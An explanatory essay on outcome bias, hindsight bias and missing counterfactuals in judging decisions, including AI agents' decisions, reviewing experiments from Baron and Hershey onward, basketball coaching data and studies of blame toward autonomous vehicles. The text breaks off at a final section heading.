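# Outcome bias and missing counterfactuals in judging AI decisions by their results

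## What separates a good decision from a good outcome?

Outcome bias is the habit of letting a decision's result change how one rates the decision when the result adds no relevant information about how good the choice was. It matters wherever people review past choices, including in malpractice suits, elections, regulation, and now the review of AI systems that act on people's behalf. Reviewers usually face a separate difficulty as well, because they see what followed the choice but not what would have followed a different one.

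Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that can use tools to take actions, books freight for a furniture shop. The shop makes £1,000 if an order reaches a customer by Friday and loses £500 to a penalty clause if it arrives late. Two carriers, Alder and Birch, charge the same price. Alder delivers on time in 90% of cases and Birch in 60%, and the agent has no other information relevant to the choice.

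The usual way to compare such options is by expected value: multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the products.

Alder: 0.9 × £1,000 + 0.1 × (−£500) = £850

Birch: 0.6 × £1,000 + 0.4 × (−£500) = £400

The £850 is the average that the shop should expect over many deliveries on these terms, and no single delivery earns that amount. Titelbaum's chapter *Decision Theory* explains expected value through a standing policy for trading shares. A trader who keeps buying shares with an expected value of $46 can be highly confident of losing money in the long run if they pay more than that, and of making money if they pay less. A policy is a rule that maps situations to choices. "Book whichever carrier is more likely to be on time" is a policy, and so is a trained AI system, though a far more complicated one.

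A shop that a single £500 loss would bankrupt might sensibly refuse a gamble with a high expected value in money. Decision theorists therefore work with utilities, numbers for how much each result is worth to the person concerned. In the freight example, though, both carriers lead to the same two results and Alder gives the better chance of the good one, so anyone who prefers gaining £1,000 to losing £500 should book Alder, however much they dislike risk.

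Booking Alder is therefore the good decision and booking Birch the bad one, and either can turn out either way:

| The agent books | On time: shop gains £1,000 | Late: shop loses £500 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Good decision, good outcome (90% of Alder bookings) | Good decision, bad outcome (10%) |
| Birch | Bad decision, good outcome (60% of Birch bookings) | Bad decision, bad outcome (40%) |

The lower-left cell is the troublesome one. Booking Birch is a bad choice, but it satisfies the customer six times in ten, so an owner who graded each delivery by its result would approve the agent's choice that often.

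Decision quality is how good a choice was given the options and information available at the time. The outcome is what happened afterwards, including the part due to chance. An ex ante judgment comes before the outcome is known, and an ex post judgment comes after. The £850 is an ex ante figure, and the gain or loss in Friday's accounts is ex post.

The distinction between a good decision and a good outcome is old. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) opens with Antoine Arnauld's 1662 complaint that people want to be lucky as much as they want to be wise, yet "fail to discriminate between fortune and wisdom". It also quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that a decision is a bet and must be judged by "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Edwards called this "a very familiar elementary point", and it was familiar to decision analysts.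 Baron and Hershey examined how far people outside the profession followed it, and found that their subjects mostly accepted the principle but broke it anyway.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Suppose the agent books Alder and the truck comes late. On Monday the owner reviews the booking.

She may accept that the risk of delay was 10% and still mark the agent down because the customer is angry and the £500 is gone. This is outcome bias, where the result affects her rating directly without changing her estimate of the risk. Or she may come to feel that the delay was obvious in advance, and put the risk at 40% when it had looked like 10% on Thursday. This is hindsight bias, which means overestimating, once the outcome is known, how likely it looked beforehand. With a 40% risk of delay, Alder's expected value drops to £400, the same as Birch's, so her low opinion of the booking follows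 logically from her mistaken probability.

Baron and Hershey use a diagram to separate outcome bias, where the outcome directly affects how people evaluate a decision, from hindsight bias, where it affects their evaluation by changing how probable they think the outcome was. To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to control for hindsight bias, which Baron and Hershey did by telling their subjects the odds. In ordinary life nobody controls for it, and the two biases can push a verdict in the same direction.

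The classic source for hindsight bias is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Telling readers how a historical or clinical episode had ended raised the probability they gave to that ending in all 24 of his comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. These results leave some doubt about how reliably his particular experiments produce the effect, but the distinction between hindsight bias and outcome bias is logical and doesn't depend on them.

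Distinguishing the two biases is also useful in practice, because a remedy for one may not fix the other. If the shop writes down the odds on Thursday, the owner can look up the 10% on Monday and correct her memory. But she may believe the 10% and still blame the agent for the late truck, and the note doesn't prevent that.

Rating a decision is also different from deciding who should pay for it. If the contract provides for that, the owner might reasonably expect the agent's supplier to cover the £500 without thinking the booking was a poor decision. Earlier research had asked people how "responsible" a driver was for an accident. Baron and Hershey pointed out that such a question may be about blame or punishment, where there can be good reasons to treat more serious consequences more severely, so they asked instead about the quality of the thinking behind the decision.

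### Who knew what

Whether a result is relevant to judging a decision depends on what the judge already knows. Baron and Hershey sort information about possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew when deciding, judge information is what only the judge knows when evaluating the decision, and joint information is what both know.

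In the freight case, the carriers' delivery rates are joint information if the owner can see them too. The late truck is judge information. Suppose the agent had also found a notice that Birch's drivers planned to strike on Thursday, and the owner never saw it. The notice would be actor information, and the choice of Alder would be better than she could tell.

If there is no actor information, the owner has everything the agent had, plus the result. The result could not have helped the agent choose, because it did not exist until Friday. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome by itself cannot improve a decision unless the decision-maker is clairvoyant. The owner also cannot learn anything from the result about the grounds for the booking, since she already has all of them. She therefore has no legitimate reason to change her rating because of the result.

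A late delivery is evidence about the agent's decision if the owner cannot see which carrier it booked and thinks Alder and Birch equally likely. Birch runs late four times as often as Alder, so the probability that the agent chose Birch rises from 50% to 80%, and the owner is right to think less of the decision. If she then opens the booking and sees that the agent chose Alder, she no longer has that reason to rate the decision lower, and keeping the lower rating would be outcome bias.

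Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair initial evidence of a bad decision when a judge has little else to go on. They suspect that outcome bias comes from applying this generally useful rule to cases where it does not hold. A defender of the lower rating might answer that real judges never quite believe they have the full picture, and that the agent may have overlooked something. Baron and Hershey allow that their own subjects may have had such doubts, but they still count the resulting judgment as biased if the judge has no good reason to disbelieve what she was told. That standard seems right for an experiment that states all the odds. It is harder to apply to a real agent, because its user may have excellent reasons to doubt that they have the full picture.

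### Chance and the unseen alternative

When a truck is late, even an owner free of both biases does not know how much of the result was luck. She also does not know what Birch would have done, which is a separate problem.

A counterfactual is what would have happened had the agent made a different choice in the same situation. Here, it is whether a Birch truck would have arrived on that particular Friday. We can't tell from the delivery rates of 90% and 60%, because they are compatible with either answer. If a snowstorm closed the only road, Birch would have been late as well, but if Alder's truck broke down in the depot, Birch might well have got through.

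Judging the booking also requires a baseline, meaning an alternative to compare it with, and this case has several. In expected value, booking Alder is worth £450 more than booking Birch and £850 more than declining the order, if declining costs and earns nothing. If the shop's previous clerk chose between the carriers by tossing a coin, the agent improves on the clerk by £225 a delivery, but if the clerk always booked Alder, the agent is no improvement. Counterfactual ambiguity means that an observed result does not establish what the alternatives would have produced or which alternative is the right comparison.

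A long record of results can reduce the effect of chance without showing what the alternative would have produced. Suppose the agent books Alder a thousand times and the profit averages close to £850. Luck has largely averaged out, so the owner knows very well what Alder earns. But if the shop has never used Birch and has no figures for it, she still cannot tell whether Birch would have earned more.

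A good decision can also turn out worse than the alternative. Suppose Birch sent a truck along the same route that Friday for another client, and it arrived on time while Alder's came late. Ignoring any effect of the extra load, the owner now has her counterfactual and knows that Birch would have left the shop £1,500 better off. Alder was still the right booking. If the two carriers' delays are independent, Birch beats Alder on 6% of days (0.1 × 0.6), Alder beats Birch on 36% (0.9 × 0.4), and they do equally well on the remaining 58%. An owner who saw both results on one of those 6% of days, and judged the carriers by that day alone, would switch to the worse one.

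People judging a decision can rarely see the results of both options. Baron and Hershey could tell their subjects what a gambler would have won with the other option, because a roulette wheel determined the result whichever option he took. They note that the same design would be impossible with medical decisions, where the outcome of the option not taken is usually unknown.

### Why AI sharpens both problems

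Booking a truck is a single choice, but AI agents now make long runs of choices, and people often see little of what happens between the instruction and the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

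Judging an agent's decisions by their results becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. If an agent picks the best available option at each of 50 steps, and each step has an independent 2% chance of going wrong through bad luck, the agent has only a 36% chance of finishing without a mishap. A reviewer who treated any mishap as a sign of poor judgment would therefore wrongly fault the agent in nearly two runs out of three. The user also observes only one of the possible paths, which number 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, even with just two options at each step.

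Users could check the reasons for each step instead of waiting for the result, but many stop doing so as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. But Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Without that approval, whatever the agent read or computed before making a choice remains actor information, available to the agent but not to the user, unless someone looks for it.

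Reviewing an AI's decision afterwards is not dependable either. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many techniques for monitoring AI systems as new and their limits as poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's own testing of models before release indicates that several of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening.

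## Do people rate a decision by how it turned out?

People do rate a decision by how it turned out, even when they know the odds and even when they think they shouldn't. The main evidence is still five experiments in which Baron and Hershey told people the odds behind a decision and its result, then asked them to rate the thinking behind it.

### Medical decisions with the odds stated

In Experiment 1, twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. One described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had made him give up a job he enjoyed. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead, and the operation succeeded. Another case, placed far from this one in the questionnaire, was identical except that the man died.

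The students used a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). On average, they rated the same decision by the physician 0.85, or mildly correct, when the man lived and −0.05, or about as good as the alternative, when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70.

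Individual ratings varied a lot around that average. In 44.3% of the paired ratings, the student scored the decision higher when it succeeded; in 9.3%, higher when it failed; and in 46.4%, the same both times. Many students said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect. One pair of cases showed no bias. A physician ordered a useless test before treating a foot infection, and students scored the order 1.15 when the infection cleared up and 1.20 when it didn't.

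The gap persisted, at 0.48, in the cases where the patient made the decision himself, which suggests that it didn't arise only because students suspected the physician knew something the questionnaire left out.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had not let the outcome influence them, yet the gaps in their own ratings ranged from 0.29 to 1.43.

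Experiment 2 repeated the surgery cases with 41 people and a finer scale, from −30 to 30, and added a decision about whether to test for cancer. Participants rated decisions higher after good outcomes, by 4.97 points when a physician chose surgery, 4.15 when a patient did, and 3.50 for the testing decisions.

Experiment 4 addressed two other possible explanations for the effect. People sometimes say "bad decision" when they only mean that things went badly, and they may blame a death on clumsy surgery. The 29 participants were therefore told that the physician never performed the procedure and had no say in who did. They also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if prospective patients would use the figure to choose a doctor. Baron and Hershey discarded the ratings of anyone who thought that the outcome should count. Among the rest, a good outcome still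 raised the decision rating by 2.90 points and predicted competence by 3.41. Both effects are small, but the effect on predicted competence is more worrying in practice because it means that a physician's luck with one patient affects whether people would trust them with the next.

### Trusting the wrong partner

These four experiments, including the gambling one described below, showed each person both the good and the bad version of a case, which may have hinted that the outcome was supposed to matter. In Experiment 5, 111 students in Baron's own class on thinking and decision making each saw only one version.

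Each subject imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win them $20 each and a black card nothing. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, but nobody knew the proportion in the "mystery" deck. The classmate drew from one deck and then from the other, and either won both times or lost both times. The subject then said whether the classmate should make two more choices for them, at prices ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5. Subjects had answered the same questions before hearing about the draws, so Baron and Hershey could count how many changed their minds.

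Of the 56 who heard about wins, 18 became more willing to let the classmate decide and 1 became less willing. Of the 55 who heard about losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The other 67 of the 111 were as willing as before.

Some of the subjects who did change how much they trusted a classmate changed it in the wrong direction. Suppose a classmate draws a winning red card from the mystery deck, then switches to the ordinary deck. The red card was evidence that the mystery deck is rich in red, so the classmate had good reason to draw from it again. A classmate who draws black and then switches has made a better second choice. Even so, 13 of 29 subjects became more willing to trust the classmate who drew red, and only 3 of 29 became more willing to trust the one who drew black.

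### Roulette, and the bet not taken

People judging a medical case can always suspect that someone knew more than the questionnaire stated. Experiment 3 used simple bets to remove that suspicion. Forty students rated choices whose results depended on a fair roulette wheel, and they were instructed to assume that the person choosing had no other relevant information.

In one set of cases, a man receives an invitation to look at some holiday cottages and can pick his prize for visiting: $200 for certain, or an 80% chance of $300. He must choose in advance by post, and he will learn how the bet came out whether or not he takes it. The other sets used different sums and odds. These are the mean ratings, on the scale from −30 to 30:

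| Riskier option, or safer option | Took the riskier option and won | Took the riskier option and lost | Took the safer option; the riskier one would have lost | Took the safer option; the riskier one would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300, or $200 for certain | 7.5 | −6.5 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| 20% chance of $300, or 25% chance of $200 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 50% chance of $200, or $100 for certain | 3.0 | −8.9 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
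| 10% chance of $200, or $20 for certain | 2.1 | −4.2 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

Students rated people who took the riskier option 9.91 points higher on average when they won than when they lost. The wheel was fair and the odds were stated, so the students had no good reason to suspect hidden information. The 80% bet in the top row has a higher expected value than the alternative, $240 against $200, but students still rated it as a mistake when it lost.

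The last two columns are stranger, because the man who turns down the 80% bet has his $200 either way and only learns what he would have won. Over the four sets, students rated the safer choice 5.03 points higher when the other option would have lost than when it would have won. The wheel offered the same sums in both comparisons, and the spin affected the rating about half as much when the man had not bet on it.

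This second effect matters because the obvious remedy for a missing counterfactual is to find it. An owner whose Alder truck came late might ask whether Birch got through that Friday, hoping to judge the booking better. One day's result from Birch is a poor guide to whether the booking was sound, but Experiment 3 suggests that it would sway her anyway, so that learning the counterfactual would add a bias of its own. She would do better to ask how often Birch gets through.

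We can't tell from Baron and Hershey's experiment whether the two effects add together. When the man took the riskier option, the safer one always paid the same amount, so students never judged a loss against different payoffs for the alternative.

### Do the findings hold up?

Twenty students are weak evidence for such a general claim. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation experiment online with 692 adults, after preregistering their hypotheses and exclusion rules. Each participant read one version of the case. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. They rated the patient's own decision 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a death.

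Psychologists often report such gaps as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. Here d was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients. Ratings also varied more after a death, with a standard deviation of 1.47 instead of 0.81. This suggests that the bad outcome changed some people's ratings a lot and others' hardly at all.

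The size of these effects is uncertain. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have drawn attention to the outcome, because participants had to say whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision. They also used only one medical scenario. Neither they nor Baron and Hershey had a group that rated the decision without hearing any outcome, so we can't tell how much success raises a rating and how much failure lowers it.

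Most of the students in the original 1988 study said that outcomes should not count, but when Aiyer and colleagues put the question to everyone in their replication, only 44 people said that outcomes definitely or probably should not. The average answer was above 4 on a five-point scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Some people may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, such as the 8% risk of death, which should count. But if we take the answers at face value, most of these people were not breaking a principle they held. The 44 who said outcomes should not count still rated successes higher, 1.71 against 0.96. The estimate of d for this small group is 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.08.

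In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a larger sample. They asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions to build AI simulations of them. One question was about a physician's decision to operate on a patient. People rated the decision more favourably when the operation succeeded than when it failed, even though the successful operation was riskier. Because the two versions differed in risk as well as outcome, the gap in ratings does not isolate the effect of outcome bias. But the difference in risk cannot explain the gap, since anyone judging by the odds should have rated the less risky operation higher. The bias reappeared when the same people judged the same version again a few weeks later.

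### Professional reviewers and coaches

Laypeople might not know enough about surgery to rate it well. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) therefore used the people who would review such cases in real life. They gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had suffered temporary or permanent harm. For each case they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the severity of the injury. The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study, and rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

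The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 when it changed from permanent to temporary. The severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases.

The study by Caplan and colleagues is weaker evidence of outcome bias in the strict sense than the roulette experiment, because they asked reviewers for a personal judgment of reasonable practice and did not fix the odds. A reviewer who read about permanent damage may have concluded that the risk had been obvious, or suspected that the file left something out. The doctor under review faces the 31-point drop in either case. Seniority may weaken the bias in medical decisions, according to a 2019 study by Liaw and colleagues that Aiyer and colleagues cite.

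People lose nothing by judging badly on a questionnaire, so the bias might disappear when mistakes have serious consequences. The economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price looked for it among professional basketball coaches in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015). They reasoned that a team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one. A coach who learns from how the team played should therefore be about equally likely to change the starting line-up after either game. If coaches change it markedly more often after one-point losses than after one-point wins, they are reacting to the result.

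Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, in more than 20,000 NBA basketball games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that won by a point and teams that lost by a point had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after.

The economists also found a source of almost pure luck in opponents' free throws, the unopposed shots a team takes after a foul. Teams make about 75% of them on average. A coach has almost no influence over how well the other side shoots them on a given night, and betting markets could not predict it either. Yet when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is tiny, but this luck should not have affected the coach's decision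 at all.

BYU News, in *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, reports different figures for the same research, with coaches changing their line-ups after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The relative difference is larger than 17%, possibly because the two accounts define a narrow result differently. In the economists' model, these hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team per season.

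A coach might know that a one-point loss means little and still change the line-up because the team's owners expect a response. This would be a sensible precaution, since NBA teams fired 12 coaches in 2016 alone. The bias would then be partly the owners', and line-up data cannot separate their bias from the coach's. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same pattern again in the NBA and also in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League, though they report that it has weakened over time.

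### Why outcomes sway the rating

People may rate a decision by its outcome because the outcome draws their attention to certain arguments for or against it. When a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death stands out as an argument against operating, and it still stands out when people try to imagine the decision without knowing the outcome.

Baron and Hershey tested this in Experiment 2 by asking people to rate the importance of arguments on each side, such as the chance that the operation would succeed and give the man a better life than ten more years in pain. They added up the scores for arguments in favour of the decision and subtracted the scores for arguments against. If attention explains the bias, this balance should be more favourable after a good outcome. It was more favourable for surgery that a physician had chosen, but not for surgery that the patient had chosen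 or for the cancer tests, and Baron and Hershey say they cannot explain the difference. In the roulette experiment, the balance shifted with what the man won but not with what he would have won. Outcome bias appeared in all five comparisons and the shift in attention in only two, so attention can explain at most part of the bias.

Another explanation, which Baron and Hershey suspected, is that people overextend a rule of thumb: they treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision even when they can learn nothing more about the decision from it. Some of Baron and Hershey's subjects stated the rule outright when asked to justify themselves. Others seemed to think of luck as a personal trait, including one who wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

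This would explain why a fair roulette wheel doesn't stop the bias, since people who follow a habit don't check whether it applies. It explains the ratings of declined bets less well, because the man went home with the same money in both versions, and a rule of judging by results should have given him the same score twice. The students must have been comparing what he got with what he could have got. Economists had already built regret theory around that comparison in 1982. In that theory, people choose partly by how they expect to feel when they learn what the other option would have paid.

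The remaining explanation is that people see the harm, decide in hindsight that it must have been likely, and conclude that the decision-maker was careless. Kneer and Skoczeń examined this in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In the first, 169 people read about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she thinks there will be no flood and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

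Participants were not told how likely a flood was. Those who read about the deaths judged it more probable, agreed more strongly that Ms Russel should have known about the risk, and blamed her more. Kneer and Skoczeń used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by people's answers to intermediate questions. After they accounted for how probable the flood seemed from her point of view and how negligent she seemed, the outcome had no statistically significant effect of its own on blame. The intermediate answers explained only about a third of the effect on punishment, however, so people wanted to punish her more for the deaths themselves.

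This is compatible with Baron and Hershey's finding that outcomes affect ratings directly. Baron and Hershey stated the odds, which kept the outcome from affecting ratings through people's estimates of the probability. They also asked about the quality of thinking, whereas Kneer and Skoczeń asked about blame. A reviewer with no record of the original odds is exposed to both the direct effect and the effect through probability estimates. The mediation result is also limited because the same people supplied all the answers, so some may have decided to blame Ms Russel first and then raised their estimate of the risk to match.

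Aiyer and colleagues tested other possible explanations for the bias by asking participants whether outcomes ought to matter, how responsible the decision-maker was, and whether most people would have made the same choice. Only the last helped explain the bias, accounting for about 15% of it in an unplanned analysis.

### What helps

Teaching people about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Baron's own students showed the bias in a class on decision making, and many participants in Experiment 4 who said outcomes shouldn't count admitted afterwards that outcomes had influenced them. People who think outcomes should count, as most of the 2023 sample apparently did, are even harder to correct.

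Showing people the two outcomes side by side reduces the bias much more effectively. Kneer and Skoczeń found that the outcome had a far stronger effect when different people judged the good and bad versions than when the same people judged both. They also cite *No luck for moral luck*, in which Kneer and Machery found that the vast majority of people judge a lucky and an unlucky person identically when they see the two cases together. The comparison probably has to be obvious, since Baron and Hershey's students also saw both versions, but with other cases in between, and still showed the bias.

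A real reviewer sees only one outcome and would have to imagine the other. Kneer and Skoczeń prompted people to think about alternative outcomes before giving their verdict. In another experiment, people estimated the risk before learning what happened, much as the freight shop's owner might write down the odds on Thursday. Both methods reduced the effect of the outcome somewhat, but neither removed it.

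Kneer and Skoczeń's most successful remedy was to have an expert state how probable the harm had been beforehand. Courts sometimes do this, though Kneer and Skoczeń think they do it too rarely. The expert should make the estimate without knowing the outcome, since the anaesthetists' ratings show that expertise doesn't protect against bias. Even a correct probability addresses only hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey's participants were told that the risk of death was 8% and still rated the physician lower when the patient died.

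A reviewer can reduce the direct effect by looking at the reasoning before the result. Aiyer and colleagues describe 2016 research in which Sezer and colleagues reduced outcome bias by making the decision-maker's intentions more prominent before people gave their ratings.

The most thorough remedy is to hide the outcome, because reviewers can't react to what they don't know. None of these experiments compared reviewers who knew the outcome with reviewers who didn't, but the swing of about 30 points among the anaesthetists suggests how much bias hiding it could remove. Aiyer and colleagues recommend the same approach for scientific journals. They cite a 2010 experiment in which Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers fabricated manuscripts that were identical except for their results. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the one with positive findings. Some journals now avoid this by accepting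 studies based on their plans, before any results exist.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers creates two problems. First, reviewers will guess the outcome if they only review failures, and Baron and Hershey note that people rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. A blind review therefore needs to include some successes. Second, when reviewers don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a fair reason for suspicion, and hiding it discards that evidence. A two-stage review could keep the benefits of blinding while still using the outcome as evidence. The reviewer would rate the decision blind, then learn the outcome, and could change the rating only by stating what the outcome revealed about the information or reasoning behind the choice.

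## Are AI systems judged by outcomes in the same way as people?

People let luck affect their judgment of machines as well as of each other. Whether it affects their judgment of machines more is less clear, because most experiments on blame for AI vary who made the decision but not the outcome. Those experiments can show that people judge machines more harshly than humans, but to show outcome bias, an experimenter has to change the outcome and keep the decision the same.

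### Credit for a warning system

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system, which gave alerts by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. They varied whether the system was active and whether the story ended with a crash or with a crash avoided. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the system each were, on a scale from −100 to 100.

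When the system was active, participants rated it 86 points more responsible after a good outcome than after a crash. The driver's rating differed by only 3 points. Longin and colleagues call this an outcome bias, because the AI's credit or blame depended on whether the human driver succeeded.

That label is doubtful because an unbiased person could reasonably hold the system responsible only for the good ending, since a warning helps to prevent a crash but does not help to cause one. Baron and Hershey had avoided the word "responsible" because of such ambiguities. Longin and colleagues also ran the crash version first and the other version later with different people, instead of assigning everyone to an ending at random. An 86-point gap is probably too large to come from differences between the two groups, but the warning's different causal role in the two endings could account for much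 of it.

The driver is a poor human comparison for the system because the driver acts, while the system only advises. Longin and colleagues cite research by Palmeira and colleagues in which people gave human advisers more responsibility for good results than for bad ones. On that evidence, people treat an AI adviser much as they treat a human one. They did not treat a warning device without AI this way. In a follow-up with 194 people, participants assigned the driver and the device about the same shares of responsibility for a crash whether or not the device was active.

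### The same manoeuvre with a human or a machine driving

The clearest test of outcome bias towards AI comes from Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* They wrote nine short traffic stories. In one, a pedestrian suddenly walks into the road, and the vehicle crosses the broken white centre line to avoid them. Another car is backing out of a driveway on the far side, and the vehicle either hits it, causing minor injuries, or just misses it. Half of the 129 participants read about a professional driver with an impeccable safety record, and the other half about an autonomous system with the same record. Each participant saw only one kind of ending.

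The effect of the outcome on blame did not differ significantly between human and machine drivers in any of the three experiments. In the first, participants rated the driver's blame on a scale from 0 to 10, and the ratings were 3.92 after a collision and 2.15 after a near miss. In the second, with 152 people, the vehicle crossed solid double lines, which is illegal in the UK, and the ratings were 5.49 and 2.90. In the third, the vehicle stayed in its lane, and people again gave more blame after a bad outcome.

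Each group had only 31 to 43 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023), did find one. In its first experiment, 206 people saw a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries in each of six situations. They blamed autonomous systems more than human drivers after accidents but not after near misses, so the outcome affected blame more for the autonomous systems. A second experiment with 200 people found the same pattern. Together, the two papers suggest that outcomes affect judgments of machines at least as much as judgments of people.

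It is unclear how much of this is outcome bias in the strict sense. The participants didn't know the odds of a collision, so hindsight may have made the manoeuvre look riskier than it was. They were also rating blame "for the incident", and a near miss leaves less to blame anyone for. In the 2026 experiments, every collision came with a statement that things would have gone better without the manoeuvre, and every near miss with a statement that they would have gone worse. The effect therefore combines the outcome with the counterfactual, which affected ratings on its own in Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment.

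### Blaming machines more for the same accident

Many other experiments compare human and machine drivers without testing outcome bias. Most find that people blame the machine more. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) found this among 2,647 people when the details of the accident were unspecified. Participants also put a lot of blame on others connected with the vehicle, such as the car company, when it was autonomous but not when a human was driving.

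*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) used accidents in which the vehicle had to kill either its occupant or the pedestrians in front of it. The 360 people in the first experiment found either choice more justifiable when a human driver made it than when a machine did. They also rated actions higher when more people survived, but the number of deaths was already certain when the driver chose, so this is not outcome bias. In a second experiment, naming the car Alina and describing it as if it had a mind narrowed but did not close the gap between human and machine drivers.

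Language models can show the same preference. According to *Road rage against the machine* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4, like people, blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for identical harm, but the older GPT-3.5 did not. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason to check any language model for this preference before using it to review accidents involving other AI systems.

Not every study finds this gap. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in all, using cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports the opposite gap. When a human and a car shared the driving and both made mistakes,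 almost 5,000 respondents blamed the human more.

Expectations about ability may explain some of the disagreement. In one situation from the 2023 driving experiments, pedestrians step into the road from in front of a stopped bus, and participants blamed the human driver more than the machine. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human to see this coming, so they tested stories with different clues. In one, a pedestrian faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out. In another, the pedestrian faces away and steps backwards into the road. People tended to blame the human more when the clues were strong and the machine more when they were weak, presumably because they expect machines to react faster. The effect was small, but it suggests that people are not simply prejudiced against machines. If a machine does react faster than a human, its failure to react in time is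 better evidence that something was wrong with it.

### Trust after an unlucky result

Trust affects whether people use a system again. In their 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would trust the driver to operate safely in future, as well as how much they blamed it. Participants trusted human drivers more than AI drivers overall, by 7.29 to 5.17 out of 10 in the first experiment. They trusted both kinds of driver less after a collision than after a near miss, and the drop did not differ significantly between them.

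The participants who read about autonomous vehicles also rated the technology in general, before and after the nine stories. General trust rose when the manoeuvres were legal and ended in near misses, but did not change significantly when the same manoeuvres ended in collisions. Illegal manoeuvres made people less willing to use an autonomous vehicle, but only if they ended in collisions. One vehicle's bad luck may therefore lead people to view other autonomous vehicles less favourably than they otherwise would. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the remaining participants whether they had lost trust in human drivers in general, so we can't tell whether this happens only to machines.

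Earlier research had suggested that people are especially unforgiving of algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people watch a statistical model make forecasts, then choose whether to tie a bonus to the model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They mistakenly held the model's errors against it more than the human's larger ones. Judging a forecaster by its record is not quite outcome bias, however, because the record is relevant evidence of accuracy.

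Later work narrowed that finding. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People seem open to algorithms at first but may turn away from them after seeing mistakes they had no power to correct.

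### Jurors and the warning a doctor rejected

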